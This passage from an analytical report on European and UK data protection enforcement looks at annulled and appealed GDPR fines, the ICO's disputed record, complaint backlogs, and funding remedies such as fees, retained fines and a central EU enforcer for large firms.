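A large fine may also take years to become final. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) reports an analysis by Alliance Risk, a cyber risk consultancy, of the €7.1 billion in fines that European authorities announced between May 2018 and May 2026. Courts had annulled or companies were contesting about €2.8 billion of that total, nearly 40%.

The annulled part is much smaller, at €761 million, or 11%. It consists of a €746 million fine against Amazon in Luxembourg and the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI. The rest of the 40% is four fines under appeal, three against Meta and one against TikTok. Just six of the 2,879 penalties in the data make up the 40%. The list leaves out LinkedIn's appeal against its €310 million fine, and including it would raise the share to about 44%.

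Alliance Risk's count of penalties is far too low. It includes only 39 Austrian penalties for all eight years, but according to EDRi, Austria imposed 62 fines in 2024. The missing fines are presumably small ones that authorities never publicised, so they matter less for the total value.

When a court annuls a fine, the regulator's staff may have to work on the case again years after opening it, as happened with Amazon in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg authority opened its investigation in 2019 and issued the fine in 2021. In March 2026 the Administrative Court upheld the essence of its findings but annulled the fine, because the authority had not first assessed whether Amazon had been negligent. Paperjam's *€746m fine* reports that the case went back to the authority, which may impose a new penalty.

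### How much of this AI displaced

AI can displace a regulator's other work in two ways. AI-written complaints take up staff time whatever their subject, and questioning AI developers leaves staff less time to investigate anyone else. The clearest case of displacement is in Austria, where the authority announced that it would put complaints first and open few investigations of its own. But its budget was also shrinking, and it did not say that AI work had taken up its staff.

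In Britain, fines in AI cases have not replaced fines in other cases. The fines that Bishop and colleagues name make up all but about £150,000 of the 2025/26 total under the UK GDPR. They concern poor security and children's data, and none is against a frontier AI developer. The ICO's talks with 11 developers must have occupied some of its lawyers, but it is not known how many or what they would otherwise have done.

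Regulators dropped some work for reasons unrelated to AI. The ICO decided in June 2022 to fine public bodies less, five months before ChatGPT came out. Portugal's paper files date from even earlier. Beyond such cases, outsiders can't tell what AI displaced from what regulators dropped for other reasons, because these authorities don't publish staff hours by subject. Publishing even a rough yearly split of those hours between complaints, breach reports, AI and other investigations would help.

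### The dispute over the ICO's record

The best-known criticism of the ICO is an open letter that more than 70 organisations and experts sent to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee in November 2025. Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025), which contains the text, describes a "collapse in enforcement activity". The signatories' main example was a 2022 Ministry of Defence leak that exposed almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban takeover. The leak put up to 100,000 people at risk, including relatives. The ICO did not open a formal investigation and, according to the letter, did not record how it reached that decision.

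The signatories also argued that weak enforcement leads to more breaches. They cited the ICO's own review of its policy on public bodies, which found 11% more breach reports and 8% more complaints about the public sector after the policy began. This evidence is weak. Organisations may report more breaches because they have become more honest, and breach reports rose by 40% in 2025/26 even though fines rose too. The Afghan case is much harder for the ICO to answer. If a leak that could get people killed doesn't call for a formal investigation, it is difficult to say what would, and a regulator with a thousand staff can hardly claim that it lacked the time to investigate one case.

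Erdos thinks the ICO is probably the best-resourced data protection authority in the world, so a lack of money can't explain why it imposed only two fines in a year when Germany and Spain each imposed more than 200. The German authorities together have about as many staff as the ICO. Between March 2024 and March 2025, the ICO's permanent staff fell by 4%, from 1,091 to 1,051, while its investigations fell by 85%. Erdos blames the office's culture, its weak accountability to complainants, John Edwards's public doubts about fines, and government pressure to promote growth.

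He also compares the ICO with food safety enforcement, where officials took 5,898 formal actions over hygiene in 2023/24. This comparison is less persuasive, because local councils carry out most hygiene inspections with their own staff, and a dirty kitchen is easier to prove than an unlawful use of data.

The ICO replies that the number of cases is a poor measure of its work. According to Decision Marketing, Edwards said in February 2026 that investigating every report would mean "reacting to noise instead of making meaningful interventions". His temporary successor, Paul Arnold, described the enforcement work as "more focused" in the ICO's *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer's foreword*. The ICO's fines did rise, from less than £5 million in 2024/25 to £33.8 million in 2025/26. But two cases, against Reddit and the outsourcing company Capita, account for 84% of the 2025/26 total, and MLex's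 *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that £18.3 million of the total is still under appeal.

The ICO also argues that fining public bodies only takes money from taxpayers. Its *Objective 1* calls the alternative "prevention rather than punishment" and gives Scottish councils as an example. After the ICO worked with them on late replies to access requests, just under half reached at least 90% compliance. The ICO also carried out 54 audits in 2025/26, and organisations accepted 99% of its recommendations at least in part. Its measure of success is generous, because it counts any recommendation on which work has begun. In the last quarter of the year it reported a 100% success rate, but organisations had completed only 203 of the 359 recommendations it checked.

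"Collapse" was a fair word for 2024/25. It fits the following year less well, at least for fines, although the ICO again investigated a smaller share of breach reports.

### What should come first

The wording of the law supports those who would put complaints first. Data protection is an individual right, most people can't afford to sue, and complaining to the regulator is their only free option. If it enforces only the rights that suit its plans, companies will learn which ones they can ignore. A single complaint can also change a whole service, as it did with the Belgian chatbot app. The drawback is that complaints can crowd out other work, as in Austria, where an authority that gives them priority now does little else.

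Supporters of bringing a few large cases argue that one decision can protect millions of people who would never have complained. Ireland's DPC has taken this approach, imposing 37 penalties averaging €109 million. It has issued eight of the ten largest fines under the GDPR, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026). But large companies appeal, and noyb calculates that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines. Spain has imposed at least 1,070 penalties averaging about €128,000, so a medium-sized company has much more reason to expect one there than in Ireland. Nobody seems to have tested which approach makes companies behave better.

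AI adds a further disagreement about priorities. Someone whose former employer has ignored a request for six months could reasonably ask why officials are holding meetings about language models. The employer's breach is certain and easy to put right, while the harm from a model may never happen. The EU also now has a separate office for the largest models. About a fifth of the DPC's engagement with organisations already concerns generative AI.

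The opposite complaint is that regulators give AI too little attention, too late. By the time the Rome court annulled the fine against OpenAI, developers had trained several generations of models. Yet according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the underlying breaches were hard to dispute.

Both criticisms can be right, because regulators can put many hours into guidance, talks and parallel inquiries into AI and still settle very little. If that has happened, finishing one AI case properly would do more to satisfy both sides than moving staff from one subject to the other.

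### Forcing governments to pay

A remedy for the backlog has to reduce the number of complaints, shorten the time each one takes or add staff. Legal action over funding is meant only to add staff. In October 2025 noyb and epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, complained to the European Commission that Austria was breaking its duty under Article 52(4) of the GDPR to give its data protection authority enough resources.

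The extra funding needed is small for a government. Austria's authority closed 3,403 complaints in 2025 with 58 employees, or about 59 each. At that pace, it would have needed about 90 employees to close all 5,300 it received. The additional 32 would cost €3.4 million a year at its present cost of roughly €105,000 per employee.

Getting the money this way could take years. The Commission doesn't have to act on the groups' complaint. If it does, it must first exchange formal letters with Austria and then go to the CJEU, which can usually impose a financial penalty only after a second case. The threat may still influence the next budget, and a ruling would help underfunded authorities elsewhere.

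Max Schrems of noyb argues that the authority would be a "cash cow" if it imposed proper fines, and that one fine against Google could pay Austria's €6 billion share of a railway tunnel. A fine of that size is fanciful, because it would be five times the largest GDPR fine so far and Ireland's regulator normally handles Google's cross-border cases.

### Fees and fines

Britain has tried making companies pay. Most organisations that use personal data owe the ICO a yearly fee, which the government sets and raised in February 2025. The ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) shows what happened:

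| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | £73.8m | £98.0m |
| Government funding | £17.1m | £7.9m |
| Fines the ICO could keep | £1.5m | £4.4m |
| Total income, including other sources | £93.1m | £111.9m |
| Staff costs | £72.5m | £79.6m |

The ICO's fee income rose by £24.2 million, but its government funding fell by £9.2 million, so more than a third of the increase only replaced public money. Staff costs rose by 10% and staff numbers by 4%. The year's surplus would have paid for about 70 more staff for a year at the ICO's average cost, and the ICO returned £0.9 million to the government.

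In August 2026, the same office warned that it had not received the resources it needed for "unprecedented" demand, according to Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026). The two positions can be reconciled, because a manager who learns in March that fines have brought in extra money can't use it to hire staff the office needed the previous autumn, and can't count on it for next year's salaries.

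Retained fines are a poor way to pay for complaint handling. The ICO may keep them only to cover certain costs, and most of the money goes to the Treasury. The income depends on a few cases and on whether the companies appeal. It could also tempt a regulator to pursue companies that can pay over those that do the most harm. Fees are steadier, but they don't rise when a company attracts more complaints. A charge for each complaint that reaches the regulator would fix that and give companies a reason to settle early, but small firms with one very persistent critic would need a safeguard.

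For now, the government is relying on faster handling. In an April 2026 answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office*, a minister presented the new sorting criteria as the response to the backlog and promised to monitor it.

### Making companies answer first

Only one of these remedies, the duty on British organisations to handle complaints themselves, is aimed mainly at the number of complaints. Under this duty, in force since June 2026, an organisation must make reasonable enquiries, keep the complainant informed and tell them the outcome. Heaton (2026), in *No, you don't need a web form for data complaints*, stresses that a complaint counts however it arrives, even by telephone.

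In 2025/26 the ICO received about 15,500 more complaints than it closed, a fifth of all it received. If the ICO keeps closing complaints at the same rate, the new duty would have to reduce the number it receives by a fifth to stop the queue from growing. That seems possible, since some people used to come to the ICO too early. But the ICO was already advising people to try the company first, so many complaints that a company could easily settle may never have reached it. The duty also creates new grounds for complaint, such as a company's failure to acknowledge a letter within 30 days. And a company that judges its own conduct has a reason to find nothing wrong, and the complainant may then go to the ICO with a longer file. Bishop and colleagues think it is too early to say whether the number of complaints will fall.

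The same law could help with AI, because section 164B of the Data Protection Act lets ministers make organisations report how many complaints they receive. According to Mondaq, ministers had not yet used this power in June 2026. From such reports, the ICO would learn how many people complain to a chatbot developer and give up there. The reports would be even more useful if developers had to sort complaints by subject, so that the ICO could count complaints about false statements separately from those about late replies.

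### Shorter complaints and less paper

An authority could also limit the length of complaints. This would not reduce their number, but it might save staff time, depending on how much of the work is reading. If a complaint takes four hours, including half an hour of reading, halving its length saves about 6% of the total. The saving would be larger if chatbots fill complaints with invalid claims that staff must check one by one, as the DPC reports.

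EU authorities would have to be careful about limiting the length of complaints, because the GDPR requires them to make complaining easy, and the F R judgment suggests that a complaint is not excessive merely because it is long. A strict limit would also be harder on people who write long complaints without help, perhaps because the case is complicated or they find it hard to leave things out, than on people who can ask a chatbot to shorten theirs. A safer design would limit only the opening summary and let people attach their evidence separately. An authority could test this by giving the shorter form to a random half of its complainants and comparing handling times and outcomes.

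In September 2025, Portugal's authority sent parliament a draft law to ease its own bottleneck. The law would move penalty cases onto an electronic system, settle which court hears appeals, and let the authority's secretary sign routine decisions. An earlier attempt failed when parliament dissolved in 2023. The change would cost little and should shorten every penalty case, but it wouldn't provide the specialists the authority lacks.

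### One enforcer for the largest firms

The EU could also move oversight of the largest companies from national authorities to a central body. The strongest reason is that a case can now fail because the wrong country decided it, as happened to the fine against OpenAI. A central body would keep its powers when a developer opened an office in Dublin, and the protection of people in 30 countries would not depend on how much the Irish government spends on its regulator.

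A central body would not stop companies from appealing, because a fine of €1.2 billion is worth contesting whoever imposes it. It may also be slow or short of staff. The European Commission had not decided its case over Grok's images after ten months, and the unit that evaluates AI models began enforcement with 36 people. The EU would also have to amend the GDPR and set clear rules on who finishes pending cases, or companies would repeat OpenAI's argument.

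The small authorities would gain less time than one might hope, since Ireland already does most of the work on the largest firms and the small authorities mainly handle local matters. In 2025 the Portuguese authority received 1,254 complaints about unwanted marketing and 1,243 about video surveillance, and its 36 staff would still have to answer nearly all of them.
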